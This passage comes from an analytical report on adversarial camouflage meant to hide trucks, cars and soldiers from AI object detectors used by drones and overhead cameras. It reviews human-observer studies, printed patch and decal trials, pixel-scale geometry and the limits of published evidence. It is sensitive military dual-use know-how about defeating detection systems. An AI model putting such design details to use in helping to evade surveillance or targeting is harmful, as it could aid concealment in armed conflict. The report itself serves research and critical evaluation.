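Only the standard that a picture be indistinguishable from the original requires an original for comparison. The drone's operator doesn't have one, and neither do the guards in the example by Gilmer and colleagues. The standard becomes relevant again if an intruder edits the video stream, because another camera or a recording may have the unedited picture.

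### Who looks at which pictures

An analyst who watches the raw video can find a truck without help from the detector. The pattern is therefore of little use unless the truck is also inconspicuous, which is nearly impossible for a moving truck on an open road. Once the analyst has seen the truck, the pattern helps only if it makes the truck look like something harmless or if the analyst explains the pattern away.

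An attack doesn't always have to escape the notice of human operators, because often they don't watch everything. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes military detectors as often the first stage in a chain that alerts human operators. If operators see only what the detector flags, they won't see the trucks it misses, so a garish pattern does the army no harm as long as it works. But if the pattern only partly works, and the detector puts a low-confidence box around a truck or labels it "bird", the operator will look at the picture in the box, and a strange pattern is a good reason to look longer.

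None of the four standards applies while a weapon guides itself on its final approach to the target with nobody watching. People may still have looked at the target before launch, and they may study the recording after a miss. If a pattern is easy to see in the recording, they can also easily collect it as training data for the next version of the detector.

Whether a garish pattern helps trucks escape detection depends on what the operators see, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the detector misses 10% of trucks in plain paint and an analyst watching the same video misses 30%. If their misses are independent, 3% of the trucks escape both. Now suppose the pattern raises the detector's misses to 80% but reduces the analyst's to 2%. Only 1.6% of the trucks then escape both, nearly half the previous share. Where operators see only flagged objects, the same pattern raises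 the share that escapes from 10% to 80%. In practice the misses would not be independent, since a small, distant truck is hard for both the detector and the analyst to spot, but the pattern would still be a poor choice where an analyst watches the video and an excellent one where operators see only flagged objects.

Software can also do the analyst's job of noticing an attack. For *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022), researchers trained one model to find vehicles and another to find adversarial patches, and scored each patch by whichever model did better against it. The patch detector did about as well on new patches as on the ten in its training set. Larger and more opaque patches were best at confusing the vehicle detector, but the paper recommended smaller and more translucent ones once it took the patch detector into account. The correlations it gives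 for this are negative, which, read literally, implies the opposite, so the advice about size is less certain than the general point that an easily detected patch exposes whatever it covers.

### Measuring whether people can find something

Camouflage researchers have measured human detection for decades, using methods that differ in how they make the pictures and what they ask people to do. Duijnhouwer (2026) reviews both in *Mapping Parameter Space Using Human Detection Metrics*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology written with TNO. Painting a real vehicle and putting it in a real landscape is the most accurate method, but it is also the most expensive and is impossible in a region at war. Researchers can instead place a 3D model in a photograph and match its lighting to the scene, or render the whole scene by computer. The cheapest option is to paste a flat picture of the target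 onto a photograph, but this doesn't show how the pattern wraps around the object and usually omits the shading that helps people see its shape.

There are two main tasks for observers:

- In a search task, the observer looks for the target and responds as soon as they find it. The result is the search time, or the share of targets found within a time limit. Outdoors, testers can also record the distance at which an observer first reports the target.
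- In a conspicuity task, the observer already knows where the target is. They look well away from it, then move their gaze closer until they can just make it out from the corner of their eye. The result is the angle between their gaze and the target at that moment. A small angle means good camouflage.

Search times are noisy because an observer may happen to start looking in the right corner. Conspicuity measurements vary less and, according to earlier work that Duijnhouwer cites, have correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 with average search time. But measuring conspicuity takes longer per picture, and the observers need training and supervision.

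Eye tracking is another option. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), most of them at a Chinese army engineering university, used it in *Efficiency Analysis of Disruptive Color in Military Camouflage Patterns* to assess how detectable each simulated military target was in pictures of woodland, grassland and desert.

*GANmouflage* (2022) also reports search trials, in this case on textures made by a neural network. The network uses photographs of a scene from several sides to generate a texture meant to hide a 3D object from people. Participants had to click on the hidden object as soon as they found it. With four input photographs, the network's textures had a "confusion rate" (how often people made mistakes) about 9% and 10% higher than those of two simpler methods, and people took longer to find the objects. The network was built to fool people, so we can't infer from these results how its textures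 would do against a military detector.

Duijnhouwer used the search task as a method for designing camouflage. Four parameters defined each pattern, and a program rendered 18,000 pictures of a target in an artificial clearing with pine trees. People searched the pictures online, and Duijnhouwer fitted a statistical model to their responses to estimate which combinations of parameters made the target hard to find. A single response carries little information, but the noise averages out over thousands of them. The thesis presents its results as evidence that such a model can predict how well a pattern will hide a target. It used only one type of landscape, with plants chosen partly because they were in the software's library, so it tests the method and does not recommend a pattern for any real place.

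### Can a detector's score replace the observers?

Camouflage assessment would not need human observers if a detector had difficulty with the same targets as people do. Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025), three of them at TNO, tested this in *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*. They used YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast detector from the widely used YOLO family, and used its confidence that a picture contained a person to measure how visible that person was.

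They first pasted a man in a camouflage suit into two photographs, one of Dutch scrubland and one of an Amsterdam street. The suits were either a single average colour or a fractal pattern, a random mixture of coarse and fine blotches like those in natural scenes. Each suit took its colours from one of the photographs, so it matched one place and clashed with the other. The detector's average confidence was 0.63 when the colours matched and 0.77 when they did not.

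Six people then searched 64 of these pictures, four times each. None had a military background, and two were study authors. They pressed a key when they found the man, pointed to where he had been, and then did the conspicuity task. The study compared the results using Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

| Comparison | Pasted pictures | Forest film |
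|---|---|---|
| Detector confidence and search time | −0.65 | −0.30 (not significant) |
| Detector confidence and conspicuity | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Search time and conspicuity | −0.84 | −0.05 (not significant) |

In the pasted pictures, people generally took longer to find the man when the detector was less confident. The forest film, a more realistic test, showed a man walking in a standard Dutch woodland uniform and helmet. The same six people searched 14 frames from it. Detector confidence still correlated with conspicuity, but its correlation with search time was too weak to distinguish from chance.

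Van der Burg and colleagues blame the small number of trials and, more importantly, how easy the man was to find. Each person saw each frame four times, while the rules of thumb they cite call for at least 20 trials per condition in the laboratory and 60 in applied work to get a reliable search time. People found the man in the film in half to three quarters of a second on average, yet the detector's confidence over the same frames ranged from 0.26 to 0.97. The man could therefore be obvious to people even when the detector's confidence was low.

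The suit with a high-contrast fractal pattern in scrubland colours fooled the detector far more than it fooled people. On the street, people took longer to find the suits in street colours, but the detector had trouble with the scrubland fractal in both places. The detector also did worse when the man was close. Van der Burg and colleagues suggest that the dark blotches made an arm or another part of the body seem to be missing. The detector apparently needed to see most of a body, whereas people can recognise someone from a small part. At a distance, the blotches blurred together and the effect disappeared.

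Nobody had optimised that suit against the detector. An attacker who does optimise a pattern can lower the detector's confidence by finding more cases like this, in which the detector fails and a person would not. The correlation in the pasted pictures comes from ordinary camouflage and is least likely to hold for adversarial patterns. Van der Burg and colleagues similarly warn that patches can fool networks without fooling people. Their method looks useful for comparing conventional uniforms or finding good hiding places in a scene, but a low YOLO score for an optimised pattern is not evidence that people won't see it.

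The trials are also a poor guide to how long a soldier would stay hidden from a real operator. The participants knew that every picture contained exactly one person, and in 1,536 trials with the pasted pictures they pointed to the wrong place four times. An operator in the third hour of a shift, watching a road that is usually empty, will do worse. On the other hand, the participants saw only still pictures, and movement gives away even a well-camouflaged target.

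### Does ordinary camouflage already work on detectors?

Even if colours that match the background make things harder for both people and detectors to find, Belgium's Royal Military Academy does not think existing camouflage is enough. Its *AI – Resistant Camouflage* describes a €0.4 million project running from 2023 to 2027. The project starts from a photograph taken in April 2022, when the Belgian armed forces presented their new camouflage clothing. A YOLO detector found the soldiers and the defence minister in the photograph with about the same confidence, and the academy calls the clothing's effect on the AI "totally negligible". A single photograph of a public presentation, where the soldiers were presumably not trying to hide, is too little evidence for that conclusion.

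The project's own plan is more careful and starts with prints for stationary targets, which the researchers intend to test outdoors in different light. They then plan to address moving targets, because some detection systems recognise the way a person walks, and finally thermal cameras.

Better evidence comes from the image-editing study by Fang and colleagues, who repainted vehicles in photographs to look like their surroundings. For one comparison, they left out the part of the training that attacks the detector, so the program learned only to make vehicles blend in. On aerial pictures of cars, copying the immediate surroundings reduced a detector's AP from 0.98 to 0.92 without the attack and to 0.18 with it. Copying a common feature of the scene, such as trees or grass, reduced AP to 0.77 without the attack and 0.28 with it. Blending in therefore makes vehicles harder to detect, but most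 of the drop in AP comes from the attack.

### Patterns meant for both audiences

Schwegmann (2022), a camouflage researcher at Fraunhofer, set out the general approach in *Camouflage methods to counter artificial intelligence recognition*. Designers use tools that show which parts of a picture drive an AI's decision, find ways to disrupt that decision, test the result on human observers as well, and look for the best compromise. Deceiving both is difficult because a pattern that blends in has little contrast with its surroundings, whereas many patches that succeed against AI have strong edges and bright colours.

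Designers have mostly dealt with this by giving the optimiser less freedom. Wang and others proposed dual-attribute adversarial camouflage in 2021. The method makes a conventional digital camouflage from the main colours of a type of scene, in the same proportions, and uses it to constrain the adversarial patch. In *Developing dual attribute adversarial camouflage for counter-AI reconnaissance*, Hübner and Schwegmann tried two ways of extending the idea so that one pattern would confuse several networks without becoming easier for people to spot.

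*Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage* (2022), from the Chinese Academy of Military Science, designs camouflage in two stages. The first adjusts the whole surface until the object differs as little as possible from the background. The second attacks the detector but changes only a limited area. To make a small visible change disrupt detection as much as possible, it chooses that area with differential evolution, a search method that repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. Like epsilon, this limits the size of the change, but the limit applies to the area of a painted surface, and the starting point is camouflage instead of an unaltered photograph.

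An army can also restrict the colours to those of the netting its forces already use, which removes the bright colours that make many optimised patterns easy to notice and keeps the pattern compatible with existing equipment. Patterns limited in such ways may still disrupt a detector. Norwegian work on naval vessels has found that fairly small greyscale patterns on parts of a ship can confuse software that classifies ships.

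### Moving the shapes and keeping the colours

The Fraunhofer paper on Voronoi diagrams gives the optimiser even less freedom. A Voronoi diagram divides a surface into cells around a set of points called seeds, and each cell contains everything closer to its own seed than to any other. If each cell has one colour, the diagram looks like splinter camouflage, an angular pattern of flat patches. The designer fixes the palette, and the optimiser can only move the seeds.

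To move them with gradients, the method needs soft boundaries. It calculates the colour at a point p by mixing the colours of all the seeds, with these weights:

weight of seed i at p = exp(−dᵢ/τ) / (the sum of exp(−dₖ/τ) over all seeds k)

Here dᵢ is the distance from p to seed i, and τ, which the paper sets to 0.001, controls how soft the boundaries are. Suppose distances are fractions of the pattern's width, and the two nearest seeds are 0.100 and 0.105 away. The nearer seed then has e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of the other, so the point takes almost exactly the nearer seed's colour. Only points very close to a boundary get a mixture of colours.

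Each pattern has 256 seeds, so the optimiser controls 512 numbers. With an ordinary patch of the same size, 256 by 256 pixels in three colour channels, it would control 196,608.

The patterns had little effect when pasted digitally over people in photographs, as in most patch attacks. At best, AP fell from 0.45 with random seeds to 0.39 with optimised ones. The patterns had a much larger effect when they covered all the clothes of computer-generated people. AP fell from 0.70 to 0.26 with a palette meant for night, and by at least 0.32 with each of the four other palettes. The effect persisted when the researchers cut the people out and placed them on new backgrounds, and when they tried other YOLO-family detectors. AP on those detectors fell by an average of about 0.37, though the most robust lost only 0.18.

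The comparison with random seeds is a good control because both patterns have the same palette and number of cells. This similarity also suggests why the approach might work on people. If a random splinter pattern in forest colours is hard to see in a forest, a rearranged one may be about as hard. But the scrubland fractal shows that the arrangement of shapes can affect people and detectors very differently, and the patterns were not tested on human observers. The paper explicitly disclaims physical stealth and leaves printing, the folding of clothes and human factors to later studies. Its suggestion that people are less likely to notice such patterns is therefore a hypothesis.

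The effect of the shapes also depends on their colours, and most of it disappeared when the researchers kept an optimised arrangement but changed the palette. An army that repaints its trucks for winter would have to optimise the pattern again, and a fabric that fades unevenly might lose its protection against the detector while still looking like decent camouflage to a person.

### Clothes for a drone to film

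Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) went as far as printed clothing in *VFACamou*. Their method generates a texture with an image generator, puts it on a 3D model of a person, and renders the person from many angles, at several sizes and in lighting estimated from the background picture. The optimiser then reduces a sum of two quantities. One is the largest overlap between the real person and any box that the detector confidently labels "person". The other penalises an unnatural appearance, and has two parts:

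- A colour penalty grows with the distance between the texture's colours and a set of common military ones, such as jungle green, desert yellow and urban grey. The weights depend on where the wearer is going.
- A pattern penalty keeps the local variation in brightness near a chosen level, because effective military patterns tend to have moderate contrast.

In digital tests, a texture optimised against one detector hid a person from it in 93% of cases and from a newer detector, YOLOv8, in 66%. Yan and colleagues then printed a shirt and trousers and used a drone to film someone wearing them. They report that the clothes still worked against several detectors as the person moved and the distance changed.

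According to the abstract, the method also reduces human detection rates. But the paper measures naturalness only by a computed colour similarity, which rose from 64% without the appearance penalties to 75% with them. It includes no test of whether people could spot the person in the clothes. Colour similarity ignores shape, shadow and movement, so the evidence for hiding from people is far weaker than the evidence for hiding from detectors.

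### Surveys about naturalness

Several studies ask people about adversarial patterns, but few ask them to find the patterns. Fang and colleagues showed participants a photograph with the vehicle boxed, the surroundings or object it was supposed to resemble, and three edited versions, one made with their new method and two with older methods. Participants then chose the version that matched best. When the vehicle copied its immediate surroundings, they chose the new method's version in 53.1% of cases, against 36.5% and 10.4% for the older methods. When the vehicle copied a common feature of the scene, they chose the new method's version in 85.3% of cases.

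In a second survey, participants chose the most natural-looking of three vehicles, all made with variants of the new method. They chose the vehicle made with the complete method 71.4% of the time in aerial pictures and 94.6% of the time in ordinary photographs.

These results show that the method copies a style better than its rivals, but not that anyone would overlook the vehicle. The first survey marked the vehicle's position, and both surveys asked only which of three altered vehicles was best, so even the one judged most natural may still look strange. In the study's car park scenes, the program made cars resemble trees. A car with the texture of a tree could match its reference perfectly and still stand out between two ordinary parked cars.

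Xie and colleagues came closer to an absolute measure. They asked 20 volunteers to rate how natural cars looked in seven kinds of camouflage. A pattern made only to match the background scored 6.3, and the lowest-rated adversarial pattern scored 1.6. Because human ratings are slow to collect, they then tried to replace the volunteers with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its scores had a correlation of 0.60 with the volunteers' scores without special instructions, and 0.93 when it was given worked examples and a set order of steps. They used GPT-4o to score 5,000 pictures, trained a smaller network on those scores, and used that network to guide the design of new patterns.

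The correlation of 0.93 between GPT-4o's ratings and people's does not justify replacing human raters, because it rests on only seven average scores and hides a bias. GPT-4o rated the three patterns that people liked least between 1.5 and 2.2 points higher than people did. An optimiser that relies on GPT-4o's scores may learn to produce patterns that GPT-4o overrates, much as an attack on a detector exploits the detector's mistakes. The volunteers also rated how cars looked, which is a different task from finding one. The cartoon car, for example, would be easy to spot however natural people thought it was.

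### Trials with both audiences

Duijnhouwer describes the closest thing to a test on both human observers and vision models. CamoX, a pattern generator from 2025, outperformed older generators against both. But its designers pasted the patterns flat onto targets, so nobody knows whether the advantage would hold on a large vehicle with curved sides and its own shadows. Duijnhouwer's broader criticism is that researchers in this area use a vision model to determine the pattern and human observers only to check the result.

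A decisive trial would not be very difficult. The detector and the observers would see the same pictures, with the truck in four versions: plain paint, the army's standard camouflage, an unoptimised pattern with the new palette, and the optimised pattern. Sixty pictures of each version at each of three distances would make 720, and another 720 would contain no truck, so that observers could not assume one was there. At ten seconds a picture, the full set would take four hours to view, and a handful of observers could share it. Repeating the trial at other angles would add hours but also show where the pattern works, since a printed design loses detail with distance and may be visible only from one side.

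Even a pattern that passed would not stay inconspicuous for ever. In *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI* (2026), published by Saab, which sells camouflage, Schwegmann warns that AI learns recurring features, so camouflage that is too uniform becomes easier to classify. Armies like uniform equipment because it is cheaper to make and simpler to check. But if every truck carries the same optimised pattern, the drone's makers need to photograph only a few trucks to train a detector to recognise the pattern itself.

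## How do range, viewing angle and resolution limit a printed pattern?

A detector receives a printed pattern only as pixels in an image. If the pattern fills too few pixels, the details the attacker optimised are lost before they reach the model. The attacker can estimate the pixel count before printing from the pattern's size, its distance from the camera and the lens.

### From metres to pixels

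A flat pattern that faces the camera has this width in the image:

pixels across = f × L / d

A pattern L metres wide and d metres from the camera is fL/d pixels wide in the picture. Here f is the focal length in pixels, which equals half the picture's width in pixels divided by the tangent of half the field of view. The ground sample distance g is d/f, so the pattern's width in pixels is also L/g.

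In their study of roof decals, Shrestha and colleagues simulated a camera with an image 1,280 pixels wide and a field of view of 84 degrees, which gives a focal length f of about 711 pixels. From 40 metres overhead, each pixel covers 0.056 metres of ground, and a decal 2 metres wide spans 36 pixels. From 80 metres, the decal spans 18 pixels and fills a quarter of the image area it filled at 40 metres.

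Each pixel from the camera on the drone watching the truck column covers 0.2 metres. The drone could get that resolution from 71 metres away with the same field of view, or from about 730 metres with a 10-degree telephoto lens. A range therefore means little unless the lens's field of view is also given. The 2-metre decal on the roof of one of the trucks would be 10 pixels wide but only 7 long, because the drone looks down at 45 degrees, so it would fill 70 of the truck's 800 pixels. The same calculation applies to thermal cameras, which usually have fewer pixels.

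### How much detail gets through

Designers usually build a pattern from small square cells, one for each value the optimiser can set. Shrestha and colleagues calculate how many of these cells share one image pixel:

ρ = R × g / s

R is the number of cells across the pattern and s is the length of its side in metres. For a 2-metre decal with 256 cells across and 0.056 metres per pixel, ρ is 256 × 0.056 / 2, or about 7.2 cells per pixel width. Each cell is about 8 millimetres wide, and each pixel averages about 50 of them. This reduces the decal's 65,536 cells to fewer than 1,300 pixels, and a fine black-and-white chequerboard would come out as flat grey. A camera needs at least one pixel per stripe, so stripes on this decal must be at least about seven cells wide. On the column's trucks, with 0.2 metres per pixel, ρ would be about 26. Even the 15-centimetre blocks that Yeghiazaryan and colleagues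 designed for hand painting would be smaller than a pixel.

An attacker can allow for the detail that a camera loses. Shrestha and colleagues blurred the pattern by an amount based on ρ at each optimisation step, so the optimiser could not rely on that detail. A more common method is to penalise total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring cells, which favours smooth patterns. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied the strength of that penalty for patterned strips placed around cars. The strips lowered the detector's confidence by 33% without the penalty, by about 80% with a moderate one and by 47% with the strongest. The tests were digital and involved no printing. A likely reason smoothness helped is that the program shrank each picture before running the detector, which would have destroyed fine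 detail.

A mismatch of scale can be much worse than 7 to 1. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, optimised a patch 160 pixels wide on xView, a set of satellite images with 0.3 metres per pixel. At that scale the patch is 48 metres wide on the ground. They printed it on paper 4 feet (1.22 metres) wide, which would be about four pixels wide in a satellite image of the same resolution. Each of those pixels would span the width of about 39 of the patch's own pixels.

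They filmed the print from a drone, which would have recorded it with more pixels than that. Most of the footage was 1,920 pixels wide and shot from 400 feet. They did not specify the lens, but if it had an 84-degree field of view, the print would have been about 11 pixels wide from directly above.

### Slant, blur, haze and ink

Suppose a drone directly above a truck with a decal on its roof moves sideways at the same height until it sees the roof at 60 degrees from the vertical. The roof is now twice as far away, which halves the decal's width and length in the image. The slant halves its length again, so the decal fills an eighth of the pixels it filled from overhead. At an angle θ from the vertical, the fraction is cos³θ, or about a third at 45 degrees. The drone can also see the sides of the truck, which the decal doesn't cover.

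Movement blurs the image. A drone flying at 15 metres per second with an exposure of a hundredth of a second moves 15 centimetres while the shutter is open, which is nearly three pixels at 0.056 metres per pixel but less than one at 0.2. Haze, like smoke, lowers contrast, even between large shapes that would survive blur. Glare can turn part of a pattern white, whatever colour it was printed. During the RAND test, the desert sun produced glare on the vehicle, and dust that the vehicle kicked up distorted the colours of the patch.

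Printers also change the colours. When Shrestha and colleagues scanned their printed chart, the median difference from the requested colour was 14.4 units, on a scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. The printed colours were 46% less vivid on average, but using more vivid versions of them did not make decals more effective against one segmentation model. Three random palettes with the same number of colours and similar vividness, but different hues, had success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. The choice of hues evidently matters, although each palette had only one optimisation run and nobody has explained the effect.

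### A patch in the California desert

Hartnett and colleagues ran one of the first serious tests of printed patches against overhead detectors. They used four versions of one detector design, Faster R-CNN. One version was trained only on everyday photographs. The other three were each trained further on a different set of images: xView, aerial photographs of cars (the COWC dataset), or drone pictures of a military Humvee in the desert.

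Mark Lee and Zico Kolter's attack changes the patch to increase the detector's overall loss. In practice, the detector reports many false objects within the patch and sometimes misses real ones elsewhere in the picture. The table gives mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, for the larger of two patch sizes in digital tests.

| Extra training and test images | No patch | Random patch, same size | Optimised patch |
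|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite (xView) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Aerial cars (COWC) | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Desert Humvee | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

The optimised pattern clearly mattered, since a random patch had no effect on the Humvee's score. But the optimised patch hardly hid the Humvee. Average recall, the share of real objects found, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The mAP collapsed because the detector also reported many objects that did not exist. The truck column might overload an operator with these false detections, but it would not conceal its trucks.

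For the physical test, the team printed patches on several kinds of paper and on fabric. They fixed some to the roof of a Jeep, laid others along its route, and filmed 22 video sequences with a drone. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

Several checks pointed to scale as the cause. Close-up phone photographs of the prints produced false detections, so printing alone had not destroyed the effect. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked. But shrinking a digital patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect in the example the team tested, and shrinking the picture around the patch did the same.

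The test is weak evidence of what a better-prepared attacker could do. The team used EOT, a method for making a pattern work across changes of view, to optimise only one of the patches. Even then, they varied only the patch's size, between half and double, which is far too narrow a range for a patch that shrank from 160 pixels to perhaps 11. They trained each detector for only one to eight hours on a graphics processor, and the satellite version performed poorly even without a patch. They also judged the physical results by looking at frames instead of calculating a success rate. They acknowledged most of these limits, but still described physical attacks as "entirely ineffective" in their impact statement, which is a broader claim than a test of one kind of attack in one desert can support.

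### Subtracting the effect of a plain sticker

With a size-matched control, a tester can calculate how much the optimised pattern adds:

net success = success with the optimised pattern − success with the control

Both rates cover only vehicles that the model detects without a decal. Shrestha and colleagues used their original decal design, before optimisation, as the control. They calculated the rates on 2,534 views of three simulated vehicles, a box truck and two pickups, that were not used in the optimisation. The table shows the results for detectors when the optimiser used evenly spaced digital colours, which gave the highest net rates.

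| Detector | Optimised decal | Plain decal | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (used to build the decal) | 5.3% | 3.4% | 1.9 points |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 points |
| FCOS | 6.8% | 4.9% | 1.9 points |
| YOLOv8n | 6.3% | 3.7% | 2.6 points |

The pattern accounts for less than a third of the nearly 7% of vehicles that the attack on FCOS seems to hide when the control is left out. With the printer's own colours, the net effect on FCOS was only 0.4 points.

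A plain object can also make a vehicle easier to recognise. The segmentation models often missed much of the box truck's featureless body, and putting a grey square on its roof improved one model's outline of the truck in 96% of the pictures. Failed attacks therefore need a control too, because the object carrying the pattern may improve recognition while the pattern reduces it.

### One decal for every vehicle and every view

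The same team measured how much realistic design limits weaken an attack. An unconstrained decal 1.2 metres wide made the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 miss 4.2% of vehicles. The team then removed detail too fine for the camera, penalised rough texture, restricted the colours and required the decal to resemble an ordinary printed design. The miss rate fell to 0.1%, and the number of values the optimiser could adjust fell from 196,608 to 378. The starting rate was already low, and the comparison has only two points at equal effort, so it does not show which limit caused the drop. For a 2-metre decal seen from nearly overhead, the full set of limits cut the miss rate from 55.5% to 22.3%, even though the limited version had twice as many optimisation steps.

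Range had an even larger effect. The next table gives success rates against SegFormer-B0 for a 2-metre decal in the printer's colours, viewed from nearly overhead. The pixel figures follow from the camera's geometry.

| Camera height | Decal width | Cells per pixel | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 75–47 pixels | 3.4–5.4 | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 47–36 pixels | 5.4–7.2 | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 36–28 pixels | 7.2–9.0 | 7% |
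| 50–63 m | 28–23 pixels | 9.0–11.3 | 4% |

Each row is based on only 55 to 68 pictures, but the trend is steep. The plain decal had almost no effect at any height, so the loss is due to the pattern. Success also fell as the viewing angle moved away from vertical, from 29% within 10 degrees to zero beyond 60 degrees, while the time of day made much less difference. The detectors showed no such trend, probably because the decal barely affected them from any position.

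An attacker whose decal had to work in only one picture would do far better. The team optimised a separate decal for each of 24 overhead pictures and compared these with decals meant for all vehicles and views.

| Decal | Vehicles missed | Vehicle pixels lost outside the decal |
|---|---|---|
| One for all, printable | 42% | 3% |
| One for all, no limits | 58% | 6.5% |
| One per picture, printable | 100% | 26% |
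| One per picture, no limits | 100% | 47% |

A decal made for one picture could erase nearly half of the vehicle around it, while the shared decal mostly affected the pixels it covered. The optimiser could therefore produce a strong attack, but requiring one pattern to work for every vehicle, height and position weakened it. PGD, like the single-picture decals, has the advantage of optimising for a known picture. Nobody can know in advance which frame the drone will record, so the single-picture results are an upper limit that no real decal could reach.

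### Twenty-one photographs without a success

To test printed decals, Shrestha and colleagues photographed die-cast model vehicles. They could use models because dividing both L and d in the pixel formula by the same number leaves the size in the image unchanged. They took 24 pairs of photographs, each pair from the same position with and without the decal. In 21 pairs, the equivalent height was within the simulated range, and RetinaNet found the vehicle in every photograph from those pairs, with or without the decal.

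If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 13.3%

That is just above the 12.1% the simulation predicted. The test is weaker still because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position as one trial raises the limit to about 35%.

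The choice of target model also made a positive result unlikely. In simulation, the decals worked mainly against segmentation models, but the one the team tried could not outline the toy vehicles well enough for a fair test, even without a decal. That left RetinaNet, against which the printed design had outperformed the plain one by only 1.7 points in simulation. The only physical success came in a close-up that the team excluded because its equivalent height was below the simulated range. The team estimates that telling a 12% success rate from zero would take about a hundred photograph pairs from a fixed position.

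### Printed patches that worked from above

Patches have reduced detection of real cars from overhead. An early study by Richard den Hollander and others, *Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection* (2020), optimised patches to hide vehicles. According to Shrestha and colleagues, it found that the patches became less effective with distance. But Du, Chen and colleagues point out in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) that den Hollander's team never printed them.

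Du and colleagues did. They attacked a YOLOv3 detector with further training on the COWC aerial photographs, at two sites in Australia. One was a side street seen from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and the other a car park seen from a drone at 60 metres. They designed a roof sheet of 1.19 by 0.84 metres and a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long, to lie on the ground around a car. The optimisation ran as follows:

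1. Photograph the site without patches and let the detector mark the cars.
2. Paste the pattern onto or around each car at roughly the size it would have in reality.
3. Vary its size, brightness and contrast, rotate it by up to 20 degrees, and add noise. Add simulated rain, snow or fog to some pictures.
4. Find the highest "objectness" score in the picture, which is the detector's confidence that a box contains any object at all.
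5. Change the pattern to lower that score, with penalties for unprintable colours and rough texture.

In one example, the strips reduced a car's score from 0.914 to 0.288. Roof sheets reduced the scores of two other cars from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396.

Woo and Lee report fuller physical results as the average score with the patch divided by the average score without it. They credit the table to Du and colleagues, and the sites, heights and patch sizes are the same, so the two papers describe one physical experiment. On the side street, the ratio was between 0.20 and 0.34 for the roof sheet, including on moving cars, and 0.43 and 0.75 for the strips. In the car park, the roof sheet's ratio ranged from 0.21 to 0.75. At a ratio of 0.3, a car that normally scores 0.9 would score 0.27, below a detection threshold of 0.5. At a ratio of 0.75, it would score about 0.68, and the detector would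 still report it.

The strips had worked better than the roof sheet in digital tests, cutting confidence by 86% compared with 73%. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which is hard to reproduce on the ground, whereas a roof sheet moves with the vehicle. Random patterns of the same shapes cut confidence by 21% and 29% in the digital tests, so most of the effect came from optimising the designs. The table of physical results includes no such control. A plain white sheet might also have lowered confidence in the street, though probably not by two thirds.

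Shrestha and colleagues cite Woo and Lee as consistent with their own null result. Woo and Lee describe differences between digital and physical tests, but they conclude that patches transfer to the physical world and can substantially weaken a detector.

Whether simulating bad weather during the optimisation helps depends on the score, although they conclude that it does not. Patches made without weather effects lowered confidence more, but those made with them lowered mAP more in every comparison, even on clear pictures. On the side street, for example, the roof sheet reduced mAP from 0.56 to 0.06 when optimised without simulated weather and to 0.04 when optimised with it.

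### Whole cars at 1:18 and 1:24

Other researchers cover the entire vehicle with a pattern, so it fills many more pixels in the image and some of it is visible from any side. Wrapping real cars is expensive, so they usually test on scale models.

In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimised a car's surface against four detectors at once, using a driving simulator with camera distances of 5 to 40 metres. They printed the result on matte plastic film and applied it to a 1:18 model. They counted an attack as successful if a detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%. The success rates for three groups of detectors were 66%, 71% and 73%, each roughly ten points lower than in the simulator. They report no rate for an unoptimised paint scheme.

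Distance also makes a pattern harder to optimise, because a faraway car covers few pixels in the image and each optimisation step adjusts only scattered points on its surface. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, copied each adjustment to neighbouring points so that whole areas changed together. In simulation, their camouflage reduced a detector's AP from 0.60 to 0.01 at 5 metres and from 0.84 to 0.04 at 15 metres. ACTIVE, an older design, was more sensitive to range, with an AP of 0.15 at 5 metres and 0.37 at 15 metres.

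On a printed 1:24 model, AP fell as the camera moved away. Liang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the detector, which recognises any car less reliably when it appears small, rather than to the attack improving with range. In the simulator, the detector's AP on an ordinary car also fell with viewing angle, from above 0.95 at low angles to 0.45 at 60 degrees above the horizon, because it was trained on everyday photographs. Part of the camouflage's apparent success from above therefore comes from the detector's difficulty in recognising car roofs. A military detector trained on overhead pictures should not have this weakness.

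In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a 3D model of the target from photographs and optimised the pattern mainly for the angles, distances and lighting where the attack kept failing. In simulation, mean average precision (AP) across six detectors fell from 0.61 to 0.07. AP fell much less on two larger, more general models, from 0.90 to 0.74 and from 0.94 to 0.67. On a 1:24 toy car, the pattern lowered AP by 6 points more than the best rival camouflage.

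A 1:24 model photographed from 1 metre appears the same size in the image as a real car at 24 metres, but only the geometry matches. The light passes through 1 metre of air instead of 24, so haze hardly matters, and the model has no engine vibration, mud or loose film. Testing on a model also doesn't show whether anyone could wrap a full-size vehicle accurately. Covering the sides, ends and roof of one of the column's trucks would take about 80 square metres of film.

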